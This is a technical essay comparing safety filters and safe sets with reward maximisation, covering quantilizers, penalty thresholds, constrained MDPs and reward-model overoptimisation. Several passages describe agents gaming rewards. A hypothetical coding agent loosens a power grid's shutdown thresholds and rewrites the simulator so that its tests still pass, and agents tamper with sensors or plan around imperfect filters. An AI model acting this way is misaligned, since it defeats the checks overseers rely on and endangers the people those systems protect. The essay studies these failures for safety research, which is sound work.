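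A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation more directly. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of the base policy's actions, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base policy. With *q* at 1 per cent, an action that the base policy takes one time in a million has a probability of at most one in 10,000. This guarantee holds even if nobody knows where the proxy is wrong. But it is only as good as the base policy, and a smaller *q* gives better scores and weaker protection. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance at what point further optimisation starts to do harm, so any such limit has to be set without knowing how much margin it leaves.

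Designers can also make the proxy pessimistic. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes using several reward models to estimate how uncertain a reward is. A designer might score each answer by the lowest rating any of the models gives it, so that the chatbot gains nothing from an answer that only one model rates highly. This works when the models make different mistakes. If they have all learned from the same comparisons that longer answers are better, they will all give a high rating to an answer that is far too long.

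Patching corrects errors as they are discovered. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the policy that maximises the repaired proxy is at least as good under the true reward as a reference policy. This rules out hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, but does not establish how far the policy falls short of the best one. Marklund and colleagues agree that a designer can usually patch any identified failure, but worry that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. They imagine a coding agent that is rewarded for reducing outages on a power grid. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

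Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show that a single wrong value in a patched proxy can be enough to cause disaster. In their example, a railway junction has two switches and so four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. If a proxy values the other three settings correctly but gives the collision the highest value, a strong optimiser will choose the collision. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and one wrong value is still enough. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. They also prove that a proxy can include everything people care about and still fail by trading those things off wrongly. For example, a restaurant agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

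A designer can keep collecting feedback and retrain the reward model as the agent changes. By Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, splitting a total distance *d* into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β*d* log *k* to the gold reward. This assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up. Even then, new rounds don't reduce the part of the error that comes from selecting for noise. They also help only with mistakes that people notice and can still correct. A grid operator who learns of the loosened thresholds from a blackout can fix the proxy, but too late to prevent that blackout.

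## Whether a safe set can be rewritten as a score

A safe set can be turned into numbers by giving every state in it a 1 and every other state a 0, so that "stay in the set" becomes "keep the number at 1". Control barrier functions do the same with more informative numbers. This only changes the notation, because the agent still has to keep the number above a threshold at every moment, while an agent with a score looks for the largest sum of rewards. Showing that the two framings are the same would require finding, for every safety requirement, a reward whose maximiser does its task as well as possible without ever breaking the requirement. Anyone who thinks that a need is only a value with a very large weight assumes that such a reward always exists.

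### When a finite penalty is enough

For one important class of problems, a safe set can be rewritten as a score. Massiani and colleagues consider an agent that earns an ordinary reward for its task and pays a penalty *p* when it enters the failure set, which ends the run. They assume that each action has a definite result, that rewards are bounded, and that a system outside the viability kernel fails within some fixed time *T*, whatever it does. They prove that if *p* exceeds some finite threshold *p*₀, every policy with the highest possible score is safe and earns as much ordinary reward as any safe policy can.

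In continuous time, they multiply a reward *t* seconds ahead by e^(−*t*/τ), where τ is the agent's planning horizon. (A discount factor of 0.9 per second corresponds to a τ of about 9.5 seconds.) The threshold is

*p*₀ = (*R*τ − *L*) e^(*T*/τ) − *R*τ,

where *R* is the highest reward per second available outside the kernel, and *L* is the lowest score that the best safe policy earns from any state inside it. The formula comes from comparing two options. An agent that leaves the kernel can collect at most *R* per second for *T* seconds, which is worth *R*τ(1 − e^(−*T*/τ)), and then pays a penalty that has shrunk to no less than *p*e^(−*T*/τ). An agent that stays gets at least *L*. Leaving is the worse option whenever *p* is above *p*₀.

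The car earns one point per metre, so with a top speed of 20 m/s *R* is 20. A car that has stopped at the wall can earn nothing more, so *L* is 0. A doomed car hits the wall within four seconds even under full braking, so *T* is 4. The sufficient penalty then depends on how far ahead the car plans:

| Planning horizon τ | *T*/τ | e^(*T*/τ) | Sufficient penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.4 | 1.5 | 98 |
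| 4 s | 1 | 2.7 | 137 |
| 1.33 s | 3 | 20 | 509 |
| 0.4 s | 10 | 22,000 | 176,000 |

With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, a penalty of about 100 points is enough, so the original 1,000 was ample. Raising it to a million would change nothing, because the best policy never incurs it. The formula can overstate the penalty a given system needs, but the exponential factor is still an obstacle for an agent that plans over a much shorter time than failure takes. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest sign the designer can recognise that failure is unavoidable, rather than the failure itself.

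Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a similar threshold for an agent that acts in steps. In their version, a failed system stays failed and pays *C* at every step from then on, and it is enough that

*C* > (*r*_max − *r*_min)/γ^*H* − *r*_max,

where *r*_max and *r*_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step, and *H* is the largest number of steps a doomed system can last. For a car that makes one decision a second, with γ at 0.9, this comes to 20/0.656 − 20, or about 10.5 points a second. The designer needs limits on the rewards and on *H*, but doesn't have to know which states are doomed.

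The ordinary reward also affects how large the penalty must be. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for resting at its target height, any positive penalty made the best policy safe. The penalty had to be at least 111 times the reward for one step when they rewarded the satellite for being near that height at any speed, because it could then collect reward on its way to a crash.

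### A failure that takes too long

The fishery does not meet the assumption about time. With a catch of 60 tonnes a year, a stock one tonne below the edge of the kernel takes 14 years to reach the floor, and a stock one kilogram below takes 41. This time grows without limit as the starting stock gets closer to the edge, so the formula gives no finite threshold.

A short-sighted regulator can raise the score by overfishing, even with a large penalty for reaching the floor. Suppose the score is the total catch in tonnes with a planning horizon of two years, and the penalty is a million tonnes. At the edge of the kernel, the boats can take an extra half a kilogram, and the stock then lasts another 44 years. Discounted over 44 years, the penalty is equivalent to about 0.3 kilograms of catch, so overfishing raises the score. A larger penalty reduces the amount of overfishing that raises the score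 but doesn't eliminate it. With a planning horizon of more than about four years, overfishing no longer raises the score in this way.

Massiani and colleagues would probably attribute this to the model. Smooth equations often predict that a system close to the edge will take arbitrarily long to fail, but real systems don't. They compare this with a model of landing honeybees in which touchdown takes forever, although real bees land because their legs reach the ground first. Natural variation in a real fishery's stock would also far exceed half a kilogram. But a computer that maximises a score uses the model it has, including the unrealistic parts.

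### When chance enters

If actions have uncertain results, the penalty can become a price again, because the car can trade a small risk of a crash for a few metres of progress. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, ask how large the penalty must be for the agent to minimise its probability of failure whatever its task. For tasks that end, without discounting, their answer is in most cases

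(*r*_max − *r*_min) × *D*/*C*.

Here *D* is the longest expected time that any policy takes to finish, and *C* is now the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the agent's chance of ending safely, which measures how much control the agent has. If rewards vary by 20 points a step, tasks take up to ten steps, and a change of policy can alter the risk by as little as one in a thousand, the penalty must be 200,000 points. Such an agent would give up almost any progress for a tiny reduction in risk, and it would still sometimes fail. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also found that large penalties slow learning.

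A designer can instead make the penalty infinite. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models to reason within a cost limit, proves that the best policy then respects the limit with probability one, provided some policy has a finite score. If no policy can meet the limit, they all score minus infinity, so the score no longer ranks them. A designer has much the same problem when the viability kernel is empty.

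Many learning algorithms also make the agent itself act randomly by adding a bonus for varied behaviour, which gives every action some chance of being chosen. *Viability of Future Actions* proves that no finite penalty then makes the policy completely safe. However, a large enough penalty can make each unsafe action as improbable as the designer likes, and can make the most probable action in each viable state safe. An engineer can therefore train with randomness and deploy only the most probable actions, though a stronger bonus requires a larger penalty.

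### Allowing a little risk

The penalty theorem applies only when no risk is allowed. A designer who can tolerate some risk needs a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the agent maximises one expected sum of rewards while keeping others within limits. Massiani and colleagues use a very small example to show why a penalty does not work in this case.

An agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or take an action that earns one point and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1 and the allowed risk, discounted in the same way, is 0.01. If the agent takes the risky action with probability θ, its expected reward and its risk are both 0.1θ. The best permitted policy therefore has θ = 0.1. With a penalty *p*, the score is

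0.1θ(1 − 0.1*p*).

If *p* is below 10, the agent scores highest by always failing, and if *p* is above 10, by never taking the risk. At exactly 10, the score is zero for every θ. The right penalty therefore makes the desired policy optimal, but it makes always failing optimal too.

This is consistent with a result called strong duality. For problems of this kind, there is a penalty rate for risk at which the highest penalised score, after crediting the agent for its allowance, equals the best score that the constraint permits. However, many policies may achieve that penalised score, and some of them break the constraint. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares this with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice does equally well with any strategy, so she can't work out from Bob's strategy that she should mix her own moves equally. *ReLOAD*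 (2023) calls the attempt to replace the constraint with a fixed penalty rate the "scalarization fallacy", and notes an exception when the limit is close to the most extreme value possible. A risk allowance of zero is such a limit.

With a positive allowance, what the agent may do in one state can also depend on where other runs begin. In another example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, each run starts on the left or the right, and only the first step counts. Moving from left to right adds one to the score but subtracts one from a second total, whose average across runs must not be negative. Starting on the right adds one to both. If half the runs start on the left, the agent there may always move. If three-quarters do, it may move only a third of the time, because fewer runs start on the right to offset the moves. Runs cannot offset each other this way when the allowance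 is zero, because then the current state alone determines which actions are safe.

For some requirements, no fixed weight works, even when no danger is involved. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much of the rest as possible at its base. No fixed weighting of the three places ensures that it does. They let the weights change, so that a site becomes more valuable when the robot has spent too little time there, and include the current weights in the state. An ordinary learner can then find the right action for each set of weights, and in the long run the robot meets both requirements with probability one. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes other methods, which add the unused part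 of a budget to the state. Bowling and colleagues explain why such additions can be necessary. If every best policy depends on the past, no reward based only on the present state and action can have the same best policies.

A different kind of score works without enlarging the state. Suppose the agent in Massiani and colleagues' example loses points only for the part of its risk that exceeds the allowance:

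0.1θ − κ × max(0, 0.1θ − 0.01).

With κ above 1, this has a single peak at θ = 0.1, as the constraint requires. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a finite κ is enough for a more general form of this penalty. But the penalty applies to the policy's total risk, so it is no longer a sum of single-step rewards. Matching the constraint exactly with a finite κ also depends on the penalty's kink at the allowance. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties typically match the constraint exactly only as their weight becomes infinite.

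Experiments also show that a fixed weight controls the level of risk poorly. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), agents crossed a simulated grid containing lava. When the penalty for lava was part of the reward, even the smallest weight tested, 0.01, reduced visits to the lava almost to the minimum, so a designer could hardly have used the weight to set an intermediate rate. Visits changed more gradually when the weights were applied at a later stage of the learning algorithm, so some of the difficulty came from the algorithm.

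### Rankings, and things that must remain possible

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, except in degenerate cases, no ordinary reward can express the instruction to maximise one total while keeping another above a threshold. This result seems to conflict with the penalty theorem, but the two are compatible because Skalse and Abate require the reward to put all policies in the right order, while Massiani and colleagues require only that the best policies be the right ones.

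For example, a car that starts at rest 40 metres from the wall earns 0 points if it stays parked. A policy that drives up to the wall but crashes in one run out of a hundred earns, without discounting, about 40 − 10 = 30 points, so it ranks above parking by score but below it under the constraint. A penalty of a million points reverses the ranking by score, but a policy that crashes once in a million runs still scores 39, more than parking. No finite penalty gets every such comparison right, although the best policy is safe in each case. Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward needs to rank imperfect policies correctly.

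Skalse and Abate also study *modal* tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". Suppose a cleaning robot can drop down a step into a lower room but cannot climb back. Nothing breaks, and the robot may go on cleaning the lower room forever. If the designer knows the house, they can write a reward that penalises the states from which the robot cannot return. In a house with a ramp instead of a step, the same reward would penalise a harmless move. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express any modal task in one known environment, but that no single reward can express it in all environments unless the task does not actually depend on what the agent could do.

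The requirement that failure remain avoidable also concerns what is possible, yet a penalty on failure can enforce it without a list of doomed states. This works because a doomed car eventually hits the wall, and the reward can penalise the collision. The robot's loss of its way back may never lead to an event that a reward could penalise. Because the penalty applies only when failure occurs, one penalty can serve many environments if doomed systems fail quickly in all of them, but the fishery example shows what can happen when they don't.

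Using a safe set still requires knowledge of the environment, but the designer can keep the same instruction for every house. For each house, a computer can find the states from which the robot can return, treat all others as the failure set, and calculate the viability kernel. The ordinary reward has to include the result of that calculation from the start.

### What still separates the two framings

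An agent could use the safety value function as its score, but an agent that maximised only this would do nothing except keep away from danger. Agents in *Viability of Future Actions* behaved similarly when training strongly favoured keeping many safe actions open. A pendulum rewarded for leaning towards 40 degrees stayed closer to upright, and a hopping robot sometimes learned to stand still.

A safety filter avoids this by treating the number as a threshold. Once the car has enough room to stop, extra room has no further value, and the car can go wherever the task requires. With a maximised score, more is always better. The penalty theorem shows that a score can imitate a threshold, because once the penalty is large enough, increasing it further does not change the best policy. Among imperfect policies, however, better task performance can still outweigh the penalty.

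The framings also differ over time, because a safe set depends on the worst moment while a score adds up all of them. Under a score, good driving can make up for a crash unless the penalty for crashing is larger than anything the agent could gain. Such a penalty exists for the car but not for the short-sighted regulator.

Even where a suitable penalty exists, the two methods make different parts of the system responsible for safety. With a penalty, the agent has to keep itself safe while pursuing the reward, and the theorem guarantees safety only once the agent has found an optimal policy. As Thomas and colleagues point out, an agent without a model of its environment has to experience some failures before it learns to avoid them. With the perfect filter that Oh and colleagues study, the agent needs no penalty, and the system stays safe even under the agent's first random policies. If the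 conditions of both theorems hold, the two agents can end up with equally good policies. While they are learning, however, the penalised agent can make mistakes that cause a crash, whereas a correct filter limits the effect of the other agent's mistakes to lost reward.

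## Whether a safe set resists exploitation better than a score

The comparison so far has favoured filters partly because it assumed the filter was correct. A real filter also depends on a proxy, such as a radar reading or a trained classifier, and an agent that exploits errors in a score might exploit errors in a boundary too. People who expect boundaries to resist exploitation better give four main reasons. An agent that already has enough of something gains nothing from more of it. A boundary takes less information to specify than a full ranking of outcomes. Mistakes about states deep inside the boundary or far outside it do no harm. And since the agent doesn't maximise the filter's output, it has no reason to look for the filter's mistakes. Each of these reasons holds only under some conditions.

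### Having enough

Suppose a reward model rates a chatbot's answers reliably up to 5 points, and higher ratings come mostly from the reward model's errors. An agent that maximises the rating will prefer an answer rated 9 to one rated 5. If the agent only has to reach 5, both answers are equally acceptable, and it gains nothing by finding the errors.

A ceiling on the reward has much the same effect. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compared different ceilings in training from human feedback and found that a lower one substantially reduced reward hacking. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model had a similar effect, lowering the proxy reward while the model's answers won more comparisons. Rewards that rose quickly and then levelled off gradually worked well, but hacking appeared later in training when the reward rose slowly and then flattened abruptly.

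A ceiling removes the incentive to push higher only for the quantity it applies to. The agent still has to choose among the acceptable answers, and if it uses another score to do so, it can exploit that score's errors instead. The agent may also never be certain that it is inside the set. Unless its choice rule accepts any good-enough option, it may then go to great lengths to raise the probability of being inside from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

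### Training up to a threshold

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tried an early version of this idea on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The model had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One proxy measured how closely its wording matched the line a person had written, and another measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of several other measures of text quality and variety stood in for the true objective.

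When Moskovitz and colleagues maximised either proxy alone, the true objective rose and then fell. They call the proxy's value at the peak its *proxy point*. Because the two proxies are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two separate peaks, so they located it by fitting a surface to the results of several runs. They then trained the model to stay as close as possible to its original version while bringing each proxy to its proxy point θ*ᵢ*:

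maximise −KL(trained policy ‖ original policy)  subject to  *Jᵢ*(π) = θ*ᵢ* for each proxy *i*.

The training algorithm handles the constraints by adding a term μ*ᵢ*(*Jᵢ*(π) − θ*ᵢ*) for each proxy and adjusting the weight μ*ᵢ* during training. The weight rises while the proxy is below its threshold and falls once the proxy is above it. Unlike a fixed weight, it can turn negative, and training then pushes the proxy back down. *MC-CPO* (2026) similarly uses adjustable weights in a tutoring system, because reward hacking can remain the best policy if the reward for keeping pupils engaged outweighs a fixed penalty on learning-related costs. In its larger experiments, varying the fixed penalty a hundredfold made no difference.

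In the GPT-2 experiment, two of the constrained methods did better on the true objective than ordinary training with a fixed mix of proxies. The better of the two also remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. Quality levelled off early when the thresholds were 10 per cent too low, and fell when they were 10 per cent too high because training carried the proxies past the point where they were useful. Another constrained method did less well. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but this method was also the only constrained one that kept maximising the proxies while they were below their thresholds.

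Setting the thresholds requires some access to the true objective, as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge. They reduced the work by adjusting the thresholds during a single run, but still had to measure the true objective at intervals. A designer who can do that could instead stop training when quality starts to fall. Stopping early works less well with several proxies, because they stop being useful at different times.

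*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the threshold method to a model with seven billion parameters, using a larger reward model as the true objective. The method held the proxy reward near its threshold, but the true reward kept changing. Many different answers share the same proxy reward, so training can drift from good answers to bad ones while the proxy reward stays the same.

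Dai and colleagues traced many of the errors to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. They sorted answers by whether the data supported every token (a word or part of a word) at that point in the text. The proxy matched the true reward in 75.91 per cent of comparisons between supported answers, but in only 58.10 per cent of those between unsupported answers, not much better than chance. Ordinary training produced more and more unsupported answers.

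Dai and colleagues' own method gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value, so training maximises reward only among answers for which the proxy's scores have some basis. With all three sizes of proxy they tried, this produced a higher true reward than the threshold method, a penalty on distance from the original model, or a group of reward models. The more useful boundary was therefore the one around the region where the proxy could be trusted, and training still maximised a score inside it. Even there, the proxy got about one comparison in four wrong. Dai and colleagues also note that real people are less consistent than the reward model used in their place.

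### How much a boundary has to specify

Sorting 1,000 unrelated outcomes into safe and unsafe takes at most 1,000 bits, one for each. Ranking them from best to worst takes log₂(1000!), or about 8,530 bits, and a score must also specify the gaps between them. A safe set therefore takes fewer bits to specify, but the information bound of Marklund and colleagues still applies to it, and the number of bits still grows with the number of outcomes unless a short rule such as "never touch the wall" can separate the two groups.

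It is an open question whether a short rule could do this for the largest risks. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, has proposed that it could, and calls this the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*. As quoted in *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality*, the hypothesis is that there is a set of features of possible futures that people can understand, and that keeping all of them near zero would make existential safety (roughly, humanity's survival) highly probable. The features might record whether an AI system has crossed certain boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world.

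Such rules need little knowledge of ethics because they leave a lot out. In a passage quoted in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, Dalrymple expects them to protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the body's boundary. The post itself expresses doubt that any finite list of rules would be enough, and neither view is proven. If Dalrymple is right, a designer could specify survival without specifying everything else people want, but would still have to add curing cancer as a goal if the AI system were meant to do that too.

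### Errors near the edge

A filter that accepts or rejects actions checks only whether the estimated margin is negative. If it estimates the car's margin at 80 metres when the true margin is 60, its decision is the same. An error of the same size in a score could change which action ranks highest, so the comparison so far favours the safe set.

However, most agents still maximise a task score inside the safe set. If the score keeps rising towards the boundary and beyond it, the best allowed policy must lie on the boundary, because a small step outwards from any interior policy would still be allowed and would score higher. *Edge instantiation* describes a wider tendency, in which the highest-scoring solution to a problem often lies at an extreme that looks very unnatural to the people who set the problem.

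For example, a car that has to reach the wall as soon as possible drives at its top speed of 20 m/s until it is 40 metres away and then brakes fully. During the four seconds of braking, its distance from the wall is exactly *v*²/10, so it stays on the edge of the viability kernel. If the brakes deliver 4.8 m/s² instead of the assumed 5, the car hits the wall at 4 m/s. A driver who had started to brake at 60 metres would have stopped in time and might never have noticed the error.

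In the fishery, by contrast, pursuing the task leads away from the kernel's edge. The largest sustainable catch comes from a stock of 500 tonnes, and the edge is at 184, so misplacing it by 10 tonnes would make no difference to a regulator who aims for 500. Boundary errors matter most when pursuing the task leads towards the edge, which is also when a constraint is most needed.

A learned boundary tends to be least reliable in these places, because ordinary operation produces many examples of cars with room to spare and few of cars that barely stopped. Dai and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy in a reward model, but a classifier trained to recognise danger is also less accurate on cases unlike its training data.

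Errors far outside the true boundary can also matter. Suppose the classifier wrongly marks an isolated patch of dangerous states as safe. A car moves continuously, so it would have to pass through states correctly marked as unsafe to reach the patch, and the filter would stop it. But software agents often choose among complete plans and can pick any of them directly, so they can reach an isolated error as easily as one at the boundary.

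### Searching 10,000 plans

Suppose an agent generates plans independently, and one in ten is harmful. A filter catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones and rejects no harmless ones, so one plan in 1,000 is harmful yet accepted. A search over 10,000 plans will meet about ten of these. The chance that it misses them all is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.005%.

What happens next depends on how the agent chooses. Write *S* for the safe plans it has found and *E* for the harmful plans the filter has wrongly accepted. An agent that maximises its task score picks from *E* whenever the best plan there scores higher than the best plan in *S*. If harmful plans always score higher than harmless ones, perhaps because they skip slow precautions, a single wrongly accepted plan is enough. The chance of a harmful choice is then:

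| Plans considered | No filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 99.995% |

The filter reduces the risk about 65-fold for an agent that compares ten plans, but barely helps one that compares 10,000. To cut the risk to 1 per cent with 10,000 plans, the filter would have to let through only one harmful plan per million generated, and so catch 99.999 per cent of the harmful ones. An agent that picked at random from the accepted plans would choose a harmful one about 0.1 per cent of the time, however many plans it had generated.

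The table describes a bad case. If harmful plans score no better than harmless ones on average, the maximiser also picks one only about 0.1 per cent of the time. Real plans aren't independent either. Ten thousand variations on one idea may all be harmless, or all get past the filter for the same reason. But an agent that learns from each rejection can find a weakness much faster than one that samples blindly.

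### Whether the agent works against the filter

A maximiser favours answers that its reward model overrates, because an answer overrated by 3 points gains 3 points. When a filter overrates a plan's safety margin, the error makes the plan acceptable but doesn't raise its task score. The agent therefore selects for the filter's errors only to the extent that they correlate with a high task score.

The post *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* argues that an agent's values don't have to withstand an adversary, because the agent uses them to choose plans and isn't trying to make them produce high ratings. It also argues that an agent that can reflect on its own thinking will avoid inputs that would mislead its values. By the same reasoning, a filter that nothing is trying to get around might only need to be right about ordinary plans.

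Training can easily make this argument inapplicable to a filter. If an agent earns its task reward only when the filter accepts its plan, training reinforces whatever gets plans accepted, including features that merely mislead the filter. The theorem of Oh and colleagues avoids this problem because it concerns perfect filters, which no plan can mislead. A designer can avoid training the agent to mislead an imperfect filter by adding the filter after training and keeping its rejections out of later training. However, an agent that can work out how the filter behaves may still plan around it to complete its task.

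### Changing the measurement

A score and a filter both depend on readings, and an agent may be able to change the readings more easily than the world. According to Wang and colleagues, agents tamper with tests and logs because the reward depends on the observed state rather than the true one. A filter has the same weakness. If the car's radar adds 15 metres to every distance, then when the car is 25 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, the filter uses a distance of 40 metres and calculates that full braking will just stop the car in time. It brakes fully at that point, but the car still hits the wall at about 12 m/s.

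A score and a safety filter give the agent different incentives to tamper with its sensors. If the car earns a point for every metre on its odometer, each false metre adds a point, so the agent always gains by faking more. A false radar reading helps the agent only when the filter would otherwise block a high-scoring action. But one change to the radar weakens all later checks, so the agent doesn't need to tamper often.

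Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that loosens a power grid's shutdown thresholds to raise a score. Those thresholds already mark the edge of a safe set, so the agent is tampering with a boundary. It also changes the simulator, which would defeat any safety filter that used that simulator to check proposed actions.

A designer can try to define the safe set so that it excludes tampering. If the state includes the radar's calibration, the failure set can include every state in which the calibration is off by more than a metre, and the filter can reject actions that lead there. But the model then has to describe every way an action could alter the calibration, and the filter needs a way to measure the calibration. It is often simpler to run the filter on a separate computer with its own sensors, though this protects against tampering only as long as the agent cannot alter either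 one.

### Loopholes beside a forbidden action

Suppose the grid company forbids the agent to change the shutdown thresholds. The agent could instead average each sensor's readings over ten minutes, so that short peaks never reach a threshold. If the company forbids that too, the agent could send more power along lines that have fewer sensors. When many plans raise the score in much the same way, forbidding the best one leaves the next best, which is often similar.

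A constraint can work well when there is only one exploit to rule out. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent trained only on a proxy reward used a "cover" action twice and delivered nothing, for a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0. An agent trained with an added constraint never used the action, and it got the same proxy reward but a true reward of 2. Since both policies had the same proxy reward, the constraint had to supply the information needed to distinguish them. But an agent in a small simulated grid has far fewer other actions to turn to than one operating a power company's software.

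Failure sets are harder to exploit than lists of forbidden actions because they are defined by the state the system ends up in. "No transformer may exceed 110°C" rules out every way of overheating a transformer, including ways nobody has thought of, while "Do not change the thresholds" rules out only one. The temperature rule still needs an accurate thermometer and a model good enough to predict which actions will cause overheating, and it doesn't prevent blackouts with other causes.

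### Margins, physical variables and safe defaults

Engineers have three common defences against an inaccurate boundary, which work under different conditions. One is a safety margin. If a designer can prove that the estimated margin is never more than ε too high, the filter can accept only states with an estimate of at least ε. Every state it accepts is then safe, however many plans the agent searches. For example, if a car must brake at 40 metres from an obstacle and its radar is never off by more than 2 metres, it should brake when the radar reads 42.

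A margin based on typical errors gives much weaker protection. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. An estimate is more than 3 metres too high about once in 740 cases, so a search over 10,000 plans will include about 13 such errors. Widening the margin to 4.75 metres reduces the rate to about one in a million, and a margin that wide is practical for a car. But designers rarely know that a learned classifier's errors are normally distributed, and when the classifier is confidently wrong, its error can exceed any margin they would be willing to set.

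Margins also remove a larger share of the safe set when there are more variables. With 100 variables, each allowed to vary over a fixed range, cutting 1 per cent off each end of every range leaves 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, of the original volume.

Another defence is to define the boundary using coarse, physical variables such as temperature, distance, money spent or network access. Blocking all outgoing connections from a computer prevents a lot of harmless activity, but it doesn't require interpreting any messages, so a search for exploits has fewer mistakes to find than it would in a classifier of harmful messages. This works when the harm can only happen through the chosen variable. A spending limit can stop an assistant from emptying a bank account, but no such limit can separate good medical advice from bad.

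Engineers can also make the filter very strict if the system has a known safe default. Wrong rejections then reduce performance but not safety, so the filter can reject any plan that is doubtful or unlike those people have already approved. A large search reduces the performance loss. If the filter rejects nine harmless plans out of ten, about 900 of the 9,000 harmless plans in the earlier example still get through, and some may be nearly as good as the best one rejected. Maximising a score doesn't allow this strictness, because some available plan always ranks first, even when all of them are doubtful.

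The default action has to be safe in every state where the filter might need it. A stationary car can wait while its planner searches for a better action, but a robot that must keep flying can't. On a power grid, the protective default is a shutdown, which may leave a hospital running on batteries.

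## What the agent does inside the safe set

Maximising a score is only one way for an agent to choose among the plans that a safety filter allows. How it chooses affects how often it ends up near the edge of the safe set, and whether it has a reason to gather resources or resist being switched off.

### Five plans for the fishery

Suppose a fishery has a stock of 500 tonnes, which grows to about 600 tonnes before the boats fish at the end of the year. The regulator is considering five possible catches, from 60 to 400 tonnes, all of which leave the stock inside the viability kernel. The score *u* is this year's catch, which is a poor proxy because it ignores later years. A catch of 400 tonnes leaves only 200 tonnes of fish, whose yearly growth exceeds the boats' minimum catch by just 4 tonnes.

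Five choice rules can be defined as follows:

- A *maximiser* picks the plan with the highest *u*.
- A *satisficer* accepts any plan whose *u* is at least a threshold *t*. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon. In the version that Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use, the agent picks uniformly at random among the acceptable plans. Here *t* is 90 tonnes.
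- A *quantilizer*, as before, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of a base distribution. Here that distribution is how often past regulators chose each catch, and *q* is 10 per cent.
- An *aspiration-based* agent, the subject of a research project called SatisfIA, chooses among plans with probabilities that make the expected score equal to a target. Here the target is 90 tonnes.
- A *homeostatic* agent keeps several variables near target values. Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, suggests a penalty that grows with the square of each deviation. The agent then minimises the sum of *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)², where *x*ᵢ is a variable, *c*ᵢ its target and *w*ᵢ its weight. Here the targets are a catch of 90 tonnes and a remaining stock of 520, with equal weights.

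The last five columns show how often each agent picks each plan:

| Catch | Stock left | Past regulators | Maximiser | Satisficer | Quantilizer | Aspiration | Homeostatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 t | 540 t | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 t | 520 t | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 100 t | 500 t | 25% | 0 | 33% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 200 t | 400 t | 4% | 0 | 33% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 400 t | 200 t | 1% | 100% | 33% | 10% | 0 | 0 |

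The satisficer picks the most extreme plan a third of the time, because its threshold sets a minimum score but no maximum. The quantilizer picks it less often because past regulators rarely did.

*New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that Jessica Taylor proved that the expected cost of relying on a quantilizer is at most 1/*q* times that of relying on the base distribution. This bound holds for any non-negative costs because quantilizing caps how much more likely any action can become. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep costs within this bound.

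The bound applies to a single decision. If the regulator quantilizes separately each year for ten years, a particular sequence of catches can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under past regulators. Quantilizing once over complete ten-year plans would bring the limit back to ten times, but with five options a year there are nearly ten million plans to compare. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that quantilizers handle badly, along with base distributions in which ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores.

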